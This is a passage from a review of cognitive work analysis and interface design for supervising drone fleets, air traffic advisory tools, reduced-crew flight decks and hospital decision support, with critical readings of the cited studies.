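Fuchs and colleagues tested their display with ten people, four of whom had used SmartUAV before. Each participant had to survey the Dutch town of Nootdorp with four simulated drones by loading a prepared flight plan and dealing with any problems. They had to cover the whole area and could not keep any waypoint from which a drone would be unable to return, but they could ignore possible collisions. They could move, add and delete waypoints and choose any height between 200 and 500 metres. The cameras covered more ground from higher up.

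Each participant flew five scenarios. In three, a battery or wind problem threatened the mission, and the researchers expected participants to delete the unreachable waypoints and raise the others. One scenario had no fault, and one was supposed to be impossible to solve.

Ten participants each flew five scenarios, which makes 50 runs, but the paper reports 40 without explaining the difference. Eight of the 40 runs failed, four of them because of avoidable mistakes such as forgetting to upload the new flight plan. Six participants solved the "unsolvable" scenario by changing the order of the drones within the search pattern, which the researchers had not anticipated. The other four failures may have come from the four participants who did not solve it. If so, the paper probably left out the scenario without a fault.

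This illustrates why CWA favours constraints over procedures. A display that listed the designers' solutions would not have helped in that scenario. But without a comparison, we can't tell how many people would have found the same solution on the old screen.

Participants gave the highest ratings to the predicted coverage and the coloured waypoints and lines. The red lines alerted them to a problem, and the shading helped them find a solution. Most people fixed the problem without finding its cause. In the "unsolvable" scenario, only one person noticed that the wind was stronger than usual. Participants did not find the wind sock or the range circles useful, partly because the wind never changed during a test run, so one look was enough.

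Fuchs and colleagues regarded this as a success, because the display had not forced people to think harder than the task required. That is reasonable, since operators can often leave finding the cause of a problem until later, as Rasmussen had argued for power plants. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that operators had "a better system understanding", because people who did not notice the wind did not know why their drones were short of range.

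The study also had no comparison display, so it cannot show that understanding was better than with the old control station. The researchers measured understanding only by asking people about their decisions and recording what they said as they worked. Fuchs and colleagues presented the work again in 2015. In that abstract, they called the evaluation preliminary and claimed only that people could control four drones and resolve failures, which the results support.

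In the test, people most often complained that they had trouble telling which drone a red line belonged to, because all four flight plans used the same colours. They had to match the lines with the charge columns. Fuchs and colleagues suggested using line colour to show status and waypoint colour to identify the drone.

The other weakness was a missing constraint. The display showed that flying higher always improved coverage, but not that it made the images worse. Without the 500-metre limit, participants would have flown as high as possible. The blood service could have a similar problem. If its display showed range but not the temperature of the blood, keeping a loaded drone on the ground until the wind dropped would look harmless.

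### Relay networks and delivery routes

Radio range was the main constraint in the missions that van Lochem, Borst and colleagues (2016) studied in *Ecological Interface for Collaboration of Multiple UAVs in Remote Areas*. The ground station and each drone had a radio range of 1 km. To watch an area farther away, the operator had to use some of the drones as relays, which drained those drones' batteries faster. Five staff members with drone experience and five students used a tablet to fly six scenarios with three to six drones in each. They earned points for keeping the area in view and lost points when drones lost contact or came too close together.

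Of the 60 runs, 20 were flawless and another 33 succeeded despite penalties. In the remaining seven, people lost more points than they earned.

The display showed each drone's battery level but not how long the battery would last or what would happen to the network when it ran out. People had great difficulty judging when a relay would have to return home. Once it left, the drones that depended on it could lose contact for a long time. Drones also lost contact for shorter periods when they flew out of range before their relay was ready. Van Lochem and colleagues recommended adding the endurance graphics from the earlier study. The two studies are not a controlled comparison, because the missions and equipment also differed, but they suggest that operators need to see how a drone's battery level will affect the mission.

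Keeping the drones separated was difficult for a similar reason. The display marked drones only after they were too close together, so it did not help prevent conflicts. Participants improvised by keeping the drones' coverage circles from overlapping, which worked because the required separation was exactly twice the radius of a circle.

People also ignored the signal strength icon and relied on the circles that marked the limit of radio range. Because the circles had a hard edge, people tended to put relays right on it, where the signal is weakest. A sharp range line in the blood service might likewise encourage flights right up to the limit.

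With six drones, the icons and an information window covered parts of the map and made it hard to move waypoints. When workload rose, people lost track of individual battery levels and sometimes gave a command to the wrong drone.

A master's thesis from the same group, *Human Control Performance in Solving Multi-UAV Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems* (Klein Koerkamp, 2017), studies a case closer to the blood service. It applies all five phases of CWA and a hierarchical task analysis to a fleet that delivers packages from one depot. When a drone fails, the operator has to divide its customers among the others. No drone may exceed its flight time or run out of packages, and only a limited number can land at the depot at once.

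The map shows the spare flight time as ellipses around the route. Each ellipse surrounds one leg of the route and contains every point whose distances from the two ends of the leg add up to no more than the leg's length plus the extra distance the drone can fly. The drone therefore has time to visit any customer inside the ellipse. A panel next to the map shows how many packages each drone has left. A timeline shows when the drones will return, and marks them in red if too many will arrive together.

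Sixteen graduate students completed 16 runs each, with four to 14 drones and 12 to 84 customers. One or two drones failed five seconds into each six-minute run. With larger fleets, the students generally made more clicks and took longer to find a workable plan, but their ratings of mental effort did not rise significantly. On average, their routes were less than 2 per cent longer than those of an optimisation program. The program had up to 30 hours for each of the eight types of scenario and found no workable solution for two of them.

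The comparison somewhat favours people, because they could delay a landing by flying a detour and the program could not. People also failed in some runs. Many found they could shift the neighbouring routes towards the gap left by a failed drone, but others were slow to find this method or never fully adopted it. Klein Koerkamp suggested teaching it, which would probably help, although operators would still need practice with problems that the method does not fit.

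In the thesis, effort did not clearly rise with fourteen drones, which sounds much better than clutter with six, but the scenario was simpler than the blood service's work. The drones flew without wind, never lost contact and avoided each other automatically, and nothing else went wrong after the initial failure. Participants had to solve one large problem and could then improve their solution or just watch. In the blood service, the wind could rise twice in an hour while a clinic is on the phone about an urgent order.

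None of the three Delft studies compared its display with an ordinary one, so they are most useful for finding design faults, which a small test can do well.

### Mixed fleets and automatic planners

The drones in the Delft studies had similar abilities, but many fleets are mixed. Kilgore and Voshell (2014), in *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems*, designed displays for naval teams of air and water vehicles with different speeds, sensors and automation. Maps show these differences poorly. An automatic planner may choose a distant vehicle over a nearby one because the distant one is faster and has the right sensor, but the operator has to open a window for each vehicle to find this out.

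Kilgore and Voshell describe three design strategies, and each could also apply to the invented service.

| Strategy | Kilgore and Voshell's example | Invented blood service |
|---|---|---|
| Make the important differences visible | A larger icon for a vehicle that can arrive sooner, and a more solid one for a vehicle with a more suitable sensor | Larger icons for whichever drones, or the van, can reach the clinic soonest |
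| Show information in context | A stack of squares for the fuel that each part of the mission will use, with a line at the required reserve | The charge needed for an extra stop, drawn against the 20 per cent reserve before the supervisor agrees to it |
| Manage the operator's attention | A small mark on the route that grows as the vehicle approaches the point where the operator must confirm a new emergency landing site | A mark at the last point of safe return that grows until the clinic confirms a battery change |

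Kilgore and Voshell also considered what a display should show when a vehicle loses contact. A conventional display might mark only the place and time of the loss, leaving the operator to remember how that type of vehicle behaves. Some continue on their route, while others soon head for an emergency landing site. Kilgore and Voshell's display shows the vehicle's expected path, its estimated current position on that path, and where it would go if contact returned.

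Interviews with operators led Kilgore and Voshell to a simpler idea, which was to let operators pin a reminder to an event in the flight plan so that it moves when the plan changes. Operators often have to do something a few minutes before an event, such as checking the fuel five minutes before a drone reaches the search area. Many work out the clock time and write it on a sticky note, but that time is wrong as soon as a headwind delays the flight. The blood service's supervisor could pin "call the clinic" to a point ten minutes before the last safe return. In a 5 m/s wind, a drone bound for the farthest clinic reaches that point after 10 minutes if it flies out against the wind, and after only 2 minutes if the wind is behind it.

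Kilgore and Voshell had not formally evaluated these ideas when they published them. The visual cues could also distract from each other. A supervisor might look at the large icon of a van that can arrive soon and miss the small icon of a drone running out of charge.

In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) of the German Aerospace Center used an abstraction hierarchy to decide what to leave off a display. They developed the display with fighter pilots who may one day direct drone wingmen. A planning system proposes missions for the drones (eight in their example), and the pilot compares the proposals and chooses one.

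The screen always shows the top three levels of the hierarchy: the expected success of the mission, its objectives and risks, and details such as timing and the danger to the drones. Icons are light grey and turn yellow or red when there is a problem. The pilot sees information from the lower levels, such as the state of an engine, only on request.

This would reduce the data overload that worries Cropsey, and it suits how participants worked in the test by Fuchs and colleagues, where they found and fixed problems at the higher levels. However, they seldom looked for causes even when the information was in front of them. Pilots may look even less often if they have to open another panel.

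The display also shows why designers need to find the equations before they draw anything. In one example, it gives a 40 per cent chance of success to a plan that meets 60 per cent of its objectives at 80 per cent risk. These figures would fit a simple average of 60 and 20 (100 minus the risk), but the paper gives no formula. A pilot choosing between two plans needs to know how the system weighs a lost drone against a missed target. Ernst and colleagues have not yet tested the display with pilots, although earlier displays based on the same approach did well in simulations with airline and drone pilots.

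### How many drones one person can supervise

However good the display is, the law sometimes determines how many drones one person may supervise. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, US rules for small civil drones allow one person to control only one aircraft at a time without a waiver. This legal limit does not measure how many drones a person is able to supervise.

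Models of operator capacity usually start with two quantities. Neglect time is how long a drone can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it back on track. While one drone works alone, the person can attend to others. The largest manageable number, which researchers call "fan-out", is therefore roughly

neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose that on a calm day each drone in the invented service needs 20 seconds of attention and then works alone for 4 minutes. One person could supervise 240 ÷ 20 + 1 = 13 drones. In a rising wind, each drone might need 60 seconds of attention and work alone for only 2 minutes, so the number falls to 120 ÷ 60 + 1 = 3. A supervisor with six drones could therefore have plenty of time on a calm morning but twice as many drones as they can handle if the wind rises in the afternoon.

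Designers can raise the number of drones one operator can supervise by shortening the interaction time. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for supervising drone fleets, attributes some delay to operators having to piece together what is happening from separate camera feeds, status panels and flat maps. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), the operator types one sentence, such as a request to check some houses for fire, and software plans the flights for up to five drones and inspects the images. This greatly reduces interaction, but it could bring back Bainbridge's problem, because an operator who has done none of the planning may find it hard to take over when the plan fails.

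Fan-out is only a rough guide, because it assumes that drones need help at regular intervals and that the operator always knows which one to help next. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme replaced the two averages with four sets of probabilities based on recordings of people at work. These describe what a vehicle does while the operator attends to it, what it does when left alone, how long the operator takes to switch to another vehicle, and which vehicle the operator chooses. A simulation then uses all four sets to run the mission thousands of times.

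To test the model, Crandall and colleagues had 64 people direct teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles. The vehicles had to collect objects from a building that would blow up after eight minutes. People collected more objects with each increase in team size up to six vehicles, but not significantly more with eight. They also lost more vehicles in the explosion with teams of six or eight than with smaller teams. The best team size therefore depends on how serious it is to lose a vehicle, which a designer cannot learn from any measure of workload.

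The researchers built the model from the 16 participants who had the most basic system. They used it to predict the results of the others, who had a visual aid for identifying objects, vehicles that could choose their own destinations, or both. Most predictions were within the margin of error, but people with only two self-directing vehicles lost more of them than predicted. Crandall and colleagues thought these people might have trusted the automation too much, which the model does not represent, but they had no direct evidence for this.

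A hospital could use such a model to estimate the effect of a new display or better automation before paying for it. But the model needs recordings from a working system, so a new service would first have to collect them in a simulator. The model also assumes that the operator handles one vehicle at a time and that the vehicles work independently, which the blood service's drones do not do when the wind rises.

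People can supervise many more machines if they command them in groups. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can, based on a 2021 exercise at a US Army training site. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset gave orders to carry out tasks such as surveying a building. Software could choose suitable robots for each order, and the robots planned their own routes and could swap places when a battery ran low. Only 3.2 per cent of 12,181 workload estimates were in the overload range.

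The study had only two commanders, both from the team that developed the system. A low average workload also does not rule out overload at a critical moment. The robots were small and inexpensive, and if one was lost, another could often take over its task. The blood service can less easily tolerate losing a drone, because each one may be carrying blood for a particular patient.

The hospital would do better to set a limit on drones per supervisor that changes with the weather than a fixed one. It could put supervisors in a simulator with the finished display, increase the wind, and record how long each drone can wait for attention and how long each decision takes. If a supervisor can handle only three of the six drones in a strong wind, the service should keep the other three on the ground as soon as the forecast worsens, because even bringing drones back adds to the supervisor's work once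 all six are in the air.

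## Supervising automated advice in air traffic control and on the flight deck

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart while moving them through a sector of airspace as directly as possible. If software proposes the instructions, the controller has to judge whether the proposed course is safe, often within seconds, instead of finding one. Pilots also have to judge what their automation is doing, and every airliner currently carries two people who can do so. Some manufacturers want to leave one pilot alone at the controls for part of the flight, with no second pilot to check the automation during that time.

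### Drawing the safe headings and speeds

Every aircraft has a protected zone around it, a flat cylinder with a radius of five nautical miles. Two aircraft are in conflict if one will enter the other's zone unless one of them changes course, speed or altitude. An ordinary radar screen shows current positions, and the controller has to work out where the aircraft will be.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology used an abstraction hierarchy of this work to design the solution space diagram. When the controller selects an aircraft, the diagram opens around it. Direction from the centre shows heading and distance from the centre shows speed, so each point between the aircraft's slowest and fastest speeds is an instruction it could follow. Each neighbouring aircraft adds a triangle covering the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and any point outside the triangles is safe.

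The triangles come from relative motion. If aircraft A has velocity **v**ₐ and aircraft B has velocity **v**ᵦ, then A moves relative to B in the direction of **v**ₐ − **v**ᵦ. The two will come too close if this direction is within an angle *α* of the straight line from A to B, where

sin *α* = 5/*d*

and *d* is the distance between them in nautical miles. The angle is 30° at 10 miles but only about 7° at 40 miles, so nearby aircraft produce wide triangles and distant ones produce narrow triangles. The triangle points roughly towards the aircraft that causes it.

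Suppose A is flying east at 240 knots. B is 20 miles further east and 20 miles further north, and is flying south at the same speed. They will collide in five minutes. At 240 knots, the triangle covers every heading within about 20° of A's present one, so A has to turn by slightly more than that, either left to pass behind B or right to pass ahead of it. If A only slowed down, it would have to fly below 167 knots, which may be too slow for the aircraft. A could also slow to 180 knots and turn 6° left. The diagram shows all these solutions together, and the controller chooses among them.

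To check the software's advice, the controller finds the point on the diagram that matches the proposed heading and speed. If the point is inside a triangle, the advice is unsafe. If it is outside but another clear area is much closer to the aircraft's planned route, the advice is safe but wasteful. The controller can make both checks without knowing how the software produced the advice.

### A clear area that is not there

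These checks work only if the diagram is right. Radar does not supply some of the data needed to draw it, such as the range of speeds an aircraft can fly. The Delft design gets the missing data from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own position and other flight data. Some field studies have found ADS-B positions up to 7.5 nautical miles from the radar positions.

In the example above, suppose B's broadcast position is 7.5 miles behind its real one. The diagram then shows conflicts on headings from about 1° to 35° to the left of A's course. Straight ahead appears just clear, although the aircraft are about to collide, and a 10° turn to the right appears comfortably safe when it is not. Advice from software that used the same data would contain the same error, so it would look good on the display.

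The controller can still notice the fault because the radar is independent. The triangle points to empty sky behind B instead of to B. This is fairly easy to see with two aircraft, but harder when many triangles overlap. The mismatch also shrinks with distance, and beyond about 50 miles the controller could not see it.

Several experiments contradict a long-standing worry about ecological interface design, that operators will go on trusting a display after its data has failed. Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2015) reviewed the evidence in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*. In one experiment, Catherine Burns compared power plant displays that combined related information to different degrees. People noticed a sensor fault fastest with a display that kept the information fairly separate, but they found its cause fastest and most accurately with the most integrated one. However, most such experiments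 involved people who were controlling the process themselves, and a supervisor who has done little for the past ten minutes may not look as carefully.

### Testing people with faulty advice

A Delft experiment in 2017 tested this with 16 students and staff who knew the diagram well but had never worked as controllers. They watched about 11 aircraft at a time while a computer gave occasional advice on resolving a conflict or sending an aircraft to its exit point. If they neither accepted nor rejected the advice within 30 seconds, the computer carried it out. The researchers had written the advice beforehand so that everyone got the same advice at the same moment.

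All participants used the solution space diagram. For half of them, clicking on a triangle in the diagram also highlighted its aircraft on the radar, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle. The researchers expected these links to make faults easier to find. Each participant did four measured runs, two in an orderly sector and two in a more complex one. In one of the two runs in each sector, a single aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind its real one, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong.

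In the complex sector, people with the links were significantly more likely to identify the faulty aircraft and explain what was wrong with its position. But they were not significantly better at rejecting wrong advice, and both groups accepted a lot of it. One person in each group accepted every wrong proposal, and only three people overall rejected nearly all of them. Two of those three had the links and usually started by clicking on a triangle, which was the quickest way to find a mismatch. Most people with the links pointed at aircraft one by one instead.

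Participants who accepted bad advice after finding the fault may have done so to get manual control rather than because they trusted the advice. They could control an aircraft by hand only after it had received advice, and either accepting or rejecting that advice unlocked the controls. Ten of the 16 participants used the buttons mainly to get control, then gave the aircraft their own instructions. The "accept" button was also above the "reject" button, which may have made it more convenient. Some participants did misjudge the fault. They thought the broadcast position was off to one side, which would make the advice inefficient rather than dangerous, so they accepted it and tried to improve it afterwards.

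People also took over when nothing was wrong. They gave about 55 per cent more instructions than necessary in the runs without a fault, and about 20 per cent more in the runs with one. In the orderly sector with a fault, the group with the links inspected more diagrams and took longer to respond, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The links had shown this group more ways to solve each conflict, and its members wanted to use them.

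The diagnosis result is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. Each group had only eight people, the difference barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.046), and the researchers tested many other measures. Six of the 16 pieces of advice in the measured runs were wrong, and the participants knew that errors could occur. They therefore had more reason to be suspicious than a controller whose software has worked perfectly for a year.

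### Insight and trust

The main design question is whether seeing the constraints helps people catch bad advice or makes them trust good-looking advice too much. The Delft experiment supports the idea that it helps, at least for diagnosis. It cannot rule out excessive trust, because no one judged the same advice on an ordinary radar screen without the diagram.

It also exposed a problem with showing every workable solution, which gives people more reasons to disagree with the one the computer has chosen, even if that one is fine. The Delft researchers called for a better balance between giving people insight and getting them to comply with advice. They suggested matching the advice to each controller's habits, because other research had found that people may reject advice that does not fit how they work. This might reduce pointless disagreement, but faulty advice in a familiar style could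 be harder to catch, and controllers would have to be consistent enough for the software to learn their habits.

I would be more worried about a display and an adviser that share a data source, as in the example with the late broadcast.

A proposal in a clear area then seems to be supported by two sources, although both use the same wrong position. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping an independent source, such as radar, on the same screen and having the software warn the controller when the two positions disagree. They could also add a separate button for taking control, so that accepting advice means only that the controller agrees with it.

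How people receive the advice also matters. In an experiment on ships' systems, *Fault management in supervisory control*, thirty maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two support tools. One gave them advice directly, and the other gave the same advice only after they entered the symptoms. The students who received the advice directly took more wrong actions. An air traffic tool could similarly have the controller select the aircraft causing a conflict before it offers a solution. This would take up some of the 30 seconds, so it would suit conflicts that are still several minutes away.

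Controllers also need enough skill to manage when the advice stops. Borst, Visser and colleagues later asked whether ecological displays could build that expertise as well as support it. In earlier process control studies, students had gained skill and knowledge over six months with such a display, although those studies had several limitations. If the benefit carries over to air traffic, a controller who uses the diagram every day should become better at spotting bad advice without it. However, the controller might learn only to interpret the triangles on the diagram and not to understand the traffic they represent.

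### Moving the second pilot to the ground

On the flight deck, the second pilot is one of the main checks on the automation and the other pilot. Fifty years ago an airliner could have five crew in the cockpit. Automation has since helped reduce this to two, the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring. Airlines have a financial reason to reduce crews further, because crews can account for 15 to 35 per cent of the direct operating costs of smaller commercial aircraft.

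Stanton, Harris and Starr (2015), in *The Future Flight Deck*, used CWA to compare the current two-pilot crew of an Airbus A320 with four single-pilot arrangements. They worked from manuals and a detailed interview with an experienced test pilot. After building an abstraction hierarchy, they drew a contextual activity template, as in the birthing unit study, with 25 functions and situations ranging from standing at the gate to an emergency descent. They then marked who is responsible for each function in each situation and counted the links between actors to produce a network.

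Two of the four arrangements include a pilot on the ground, who would help with navigation, communication and aircraft configuration. The pilot on board would still fly the aircraft. Engineers on the ground would monitor the aircraft's systems, and flight planners could send new routes to its computers. Two arrangements include a "system mirror", a copy of the aircraft's automation that runs on the ground and reports any difference between its results and those on board.

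The table gives the number of responsibilities the model assigns to each pilot. Density is the share of possible links between actors that exist, and Stanton and colleagues treat a denser network as more robust. The last column shows density recalculated from the number of actors in each network.

| Arrangement | Pilot on board | Second pilot | Published density | Recalculated density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
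| Two pilots on board | 90 | 160 | 0.422 | 0.68 |
| One pilot alone | 217 | none | 0.266 | 0.57 |
| One pilot and a mirror | 217 | none | 0.377 | 0.61 |
| One pilot and a ground pilot | 90 | 160 | 0.422 | 0.68 |
| One pilot, a ground pilot and a mirror | 90 | 160 | 0.555 | 0.69 |

Without a ground pilot, the pilot on board has about 2.4 times as many responsibilities as the pilot flying has now. With a ground pilot, the monitoring pilot's 160 responsibilities all move to the ground. The aircraft's automation has 143 responsibilities in every arrangement, so the model compares places to put the second pilot's work but does not test whether smarter automation could do it.

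Stanton and colleagues concluded that the last arrangement was the most resilient, more so than today's crew. The published densities support this conclusion less than they seem to. They match the number of links divided by 45, the maximum for ten actors, but the networks have only seven to nine actors. An arrangement therefore scores higher simply for having more actors. When each network's links are divided by the maximum for its own number of actors, the best arrangement and the present crew have almost equal densities.

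The finding that operating with a ground pilot closely resembles current operations also follows from the model's design, because the analysts gave the ground pilot the same links as the monitoring pilot, which made the two networks identical. In a real cockpit, the monitoring pilot can see the other pilot's hands, notice if that pilot looks unwell, and reach the controls. A ground pilot would depend on a data link for all of this.

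The comparison is more useful for showing how much depends on one person. Without a ground pilot, nearly all communication between the other actors passes through the pilot on board. A ground pilot shares that role and gives information a second route. Schmid and Stanton (2019), in *The Training of Operators in SPO*, report that later system analyses also ruled out a single pilot without ground support because this arrangement was less resilient to safety and security problems.

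The mirror uses the same inputs as the onboard automation, so it could reveal a computing error but not a false sensor reading. Detecting a false reading would require a separate measurement. An air traffic display that uses the same data as the advice has the same weakness.

### Workload and incapacitation

Counting responsibilities does not measure workload, because checking the fuel on a quiet cruise and dealing with an engine fire may each count once. The total also leaves out timing, as static models generally do. The model gives the ground pilot the work of only one aircraft, but much of the expected saving comes from having a ground pilot support several, and they could all need help in the same storm.

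Stanton and colleagues argue that a second pilot also adds work, because the two pilots have to coordinate. Poor teamwork contributed to nearly 23 per cent of fatal commercial jet accidents in one review, and observers on routine flights found that crews often missed errors. But they concede that nobody knows how many accidents second pilots have prevented, since caught mistakes seldom leave a record.

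Pilot incapacitation is rare. Researchers found 39 cases of incapacitation and 11 of impairment among US airline pilots between 1993 and 1998, or about one for every 1.7 million flight hours. Only two of the 50 led to an accident, and neither was fatal. However, these flights had a second pilot who could take over. If nobody could, the accident rate from such events might be as much as 25 times higher. A ground pilot could prevent many of those accidents, provided that somebody notices the problem and the data link works. The network model represents neither condition. Stanton and colleagues planned to test their arrangements with pilots in simulators, where they could at least measure how long a takeover takes.

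### Where regulators stood in 2026

According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any other commercial aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed a limited change that would let one pilot fly during the cruise while the other sleeps.

In 2025, after a research project that included simulator experiments, EASA concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that, with current cockpits, having one pilot fly while the other rests would be as safe as the present arrangement. Its concerns included fatigue, the loss of cross-checks, detecting an incapacitated pilot, and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking). A pilot called back from a nap may reach the cockpit within a minute but need longer to judge the situation properly. The crew comparison by Stanton and colleagues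 covers none of these concerns because it treats every actor as fully available.

EASA is now focusing on "smart cockpits" that monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload. These systems must first be shown to work with two pilots. This is a cautious way to test whether a monitor can detect a drowsy pilot, but it will reveal less about how a pilot copes alone. According to FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit*, a decision on new rules is expected at the end of the decade. EASA is also writing general rules for aviation AI that assists or works with people. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to public comments on its first proposal.

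Pilots' unions oppose any reduction in flight crew. In *RCO Update*, an article for the largest of these unions, Francis (2025) credits their campaign with stalling a plan to fly the Airbus A350 with a reduced crew by 2026. The unions have jobs to protect, but EASA's findings support their main safety argument. The unions do not regard the matter as closed, and in December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation announced that it had joined the campaign in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

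The latest US dispute concerns business jets. For over forty years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let some pilots fly certain two-pilot Cessna Citations alone. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended these exemptions in September because of safety concerns and widespread failure to follow their conditions. A month later, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reported that the agency's head supported exploring another way to allow such flights.

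The FAA granted the first exemption in 1984 on the grounds that no data specifically showed a loss of safety. EASA instead wanted evidence that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two, which is much harder to provide for an operation that airlines have never flown.

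## Using the method for healthcare decision support and assistive technology

Unlike the aircraft and drones in the earlier examples, a patient's body has no design documents for an analyst to consult, and hospital staff can observe it only in part. An anaesthetist can read blood pressure from a monitor but often has to infer how much blood is reaching the organs. Two patients with the same readings may also react differently to the same drug.

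A hospital's purposes often conflict. Helping a weak patient to stand may speed recovery but also risks a fall. Several professions treat the same patient at once, as in the birthing unit study, and each has its own training, rules and share of the information. Patients also have their own wishes and may refuse treatment, so the analyst has to decide whether the patient is something the staff work on, an actor who shares the work, or both.

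Some researchers have argued that work domain analysis does not suit health care because the method grew out of engineered systems that obey natural laws, whereas goals, values and shared rules govern much of what happens in a hospital (Aminoff and Meijer, 2021, *Context and Complexity in Telemedicine Evaluation*). Analysts have used it in hospitals anyway. *Twenty Years of Cognitive Work Analysis in Health Care* (Jiancaro, Jamieson and Mihailidis, 2013) reviewed 39 articles, 28 of them about acute care, and noted that little was known about how effective the method was.

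### The patient's body or the care organisation

In *Work domain analysis of patient monitoring in the operating room*, Hajdukiewicz, Doyle and colleagues (1998) treated the patient's body as the work domain. They described the patient at several levels of abstraction and detail, drawing on published research, discussions with anaesthetists, observation of operations and simulator sessions. They considered the model useful for training and display design.

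A relationship from basic physiology shows what a model of the body can contribute. Apart from a small correction for the pressure in the veins,

mean blood pressure = blood flow from the heart × resistance of the blood vessels

If the heart pumps 5 litres a minute against a resistance of 18 units, the pressure is 90 mmHg. If the flow falls to 3 litres a minute and the vessels tighten until the resistance is 30 units, the pressure is still 90 mmHg, but the organs receive 40 per cent less blood. An anaesthetist who watches only the pressure would see nothing wrong. A model of the body that connects pressure, flow and resistance lets a designer see that the display also needs to indicate flow.

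St-Maurice and Burns (2017), in *Modeling Patient Treatment With Medical Records*, observe that many earlier models treat patients as biomedical machines. Such models leave out whether the patient wants the treatment or can afford it. That is reasonable during surgery, when the patient is unconscious, but not in a family doctor's office. St-Maurice and Burns therefore modelled the treatment of patients in Ontario from the clinician's point of view. They read textbooks and professional standards, worked with eight experts over 12 months, and went through ten versions before the final one. A family physician also took notes during a week of practice to check that the model covered the important concepts and decisions.

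The resulting abstraction hierarchy has five purposes: improving the patient's health, educating the patient, paying the clinician, keeping the health system affordable and protecting the public. A clinician can usually serve all five, but sometimes has to choose. Taking away an elderly patient's driving licence may protect other people but leave the patient isolated. Some doctors who are paid per visit deal with only one problem at a time, which increases their income but is not based on what is best for the patient. The table compares this model with a simplified model of the body, included only as an illustration.

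| Level | An anaesthetised patient's body (illustration) | Treatment in Ontario (St-Maurice and Burns) |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Keep the patient alive and the organs undamaged | Health, education, payment, affordable care, public safety |
| Values and priority measures | Balance of oxygen supply and demand; balance of fluids | Patient's means and beliefs; professional standards; risks, costs and outcomes |
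| Purpose-related functions | Circulation, breathing | Triage, assessment, treatment, transfer of care |
| Object-related processes | Pumping of the heart, tightening of the vessels | What the patient, staff, forms and medical records contribute |
| Physical objects | Heart, lungs, blood vessels | Details such as the severity of symptoms, family support and the location of records |

A designer can use a model of the body to decide what a monitor should measure and which readings belong together. Much of this model will hold in any hospital, because physiology does not depend on the health system. A model of care helps explain why a clinician might ignore medically sound advice. For instance, if software recommends physiotherapy that a patient cannot pay for, the clinician may teach the patient some exercises instead. However, the care model reflects Ontario's publicly funded system, so an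 analyst elsewhere would have to check whether even its purposes apply.

Many devices need models of both the body and the organisation. An infusion pump acts on the body, but the prescription, the label on the drug and the time a nurse has to respond to an alarm belong to the organisation.

Neither model is enough for designing technology that patients operate at home. St-Maurice and Burns left out what patients do between visits, such as deciding not to take a medicine, and suggested building a second hierarchy with the patient in control. They also mentioned an earlier study of managing blood pressure at home, in which Rezai and Burns modelled the patient's values, skills, abilities and sources of support. Designers of assistive technology need this information because the patient operates it.

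### From a constraint to a requirement in intensive care

At least half of intensive-care patients lose some of their ability to do everyday activities. Guidelines recommend getting patients moving early, first with exercises in bed, then in a chair and finally on foot, but hospitals do this inconsistently. In *Supporting Decision-Making About Patient Mobility in the Intensive Care Unit*, Krupp, Steege and colleagues (2022) used work domain analysis to find out what nurses need to know when deciding whether to move a patient.

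The study covered two units in a city in the American Midwest, one with 24 beds and one with 12. The researchers drafted the model from hospital policies and published guidelines, watched four nurses for a total of 32 hours, and interviewed 20 nurses for 45 to 60 minutes each. Later interviewees also looked for missing, unclear or redundant entries in the model.

The nurses balanced four priorities: patients' outcomes, their own safety, their own competence, and the flow of patients through the unit. One nurse had put a patient back to bed early because two very sick people were about to arrive. Another admitted that fear of falls made it hard to find the right balance, even with patients who seemed alert.

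One of the constraints concerned the patient's stability, and it led to a design requirement in four steps:

1. **Find the constraint.** A single reading does not tell a nurse whether a patient is stable enough to get up. If a patient's heart rate or need for blood pressure drugs had fluctuated overnight, one nurse would wait for "4 to 6 hours of stability".
2. **Ask why it matters.** Nurses judge stability so that they can set a suitable goal for each patient. A patient who gets up too soon may come to harm, and one who stays in bed too long loses strength.
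3. **Ask how nurses meet it.** They combine information from many places, including the bedside monitor, the medical record, the previous nurse and the family. In the model, the process of combining information has links to ten of the 12 physical objects.
4. **State the requirement.** The display should show trends in the measurements that nurses already use to judge stability, such as vital signs, breathing and level of sedation.

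The fourth step rules out a screen that shows only current values, even if it includes all the right measurements. The designer still has to decide how far back the trends should go. The nurse who wanted several hours of stability had just come on shift and was asking about the night before, so a display that started with the current shift would leave out the period the nurse was asking about.

Because nurses searched for what a patient had been able to do before, Krupp and colleagues also recommended adding a mobility score and its history to the record. They proposed showing patient and unit information together so that staff could prioritize someone who had been in bed for a long time. A model of the body alone would not lead to this proposal, because it would leave out other patients and the available staff.

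Krupp and colleagues thought that a shared display of every patient's mobility might encourage the team to take responsibility for it, but it could also pressure a nurse to move a patient who is not ready. The display would not provide more staff, and one nurse usually needed two or three people to help, depending on how many lines were attached to the patient and whether the patient had a breathing tube.

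A robot that helped patients stand by supporting their weight might replace one helper, but someone would still have to look after the lines and the tube. The nurses also complained that walkers were large and slow to arrive, and a robot shared between wards could have the same problems.

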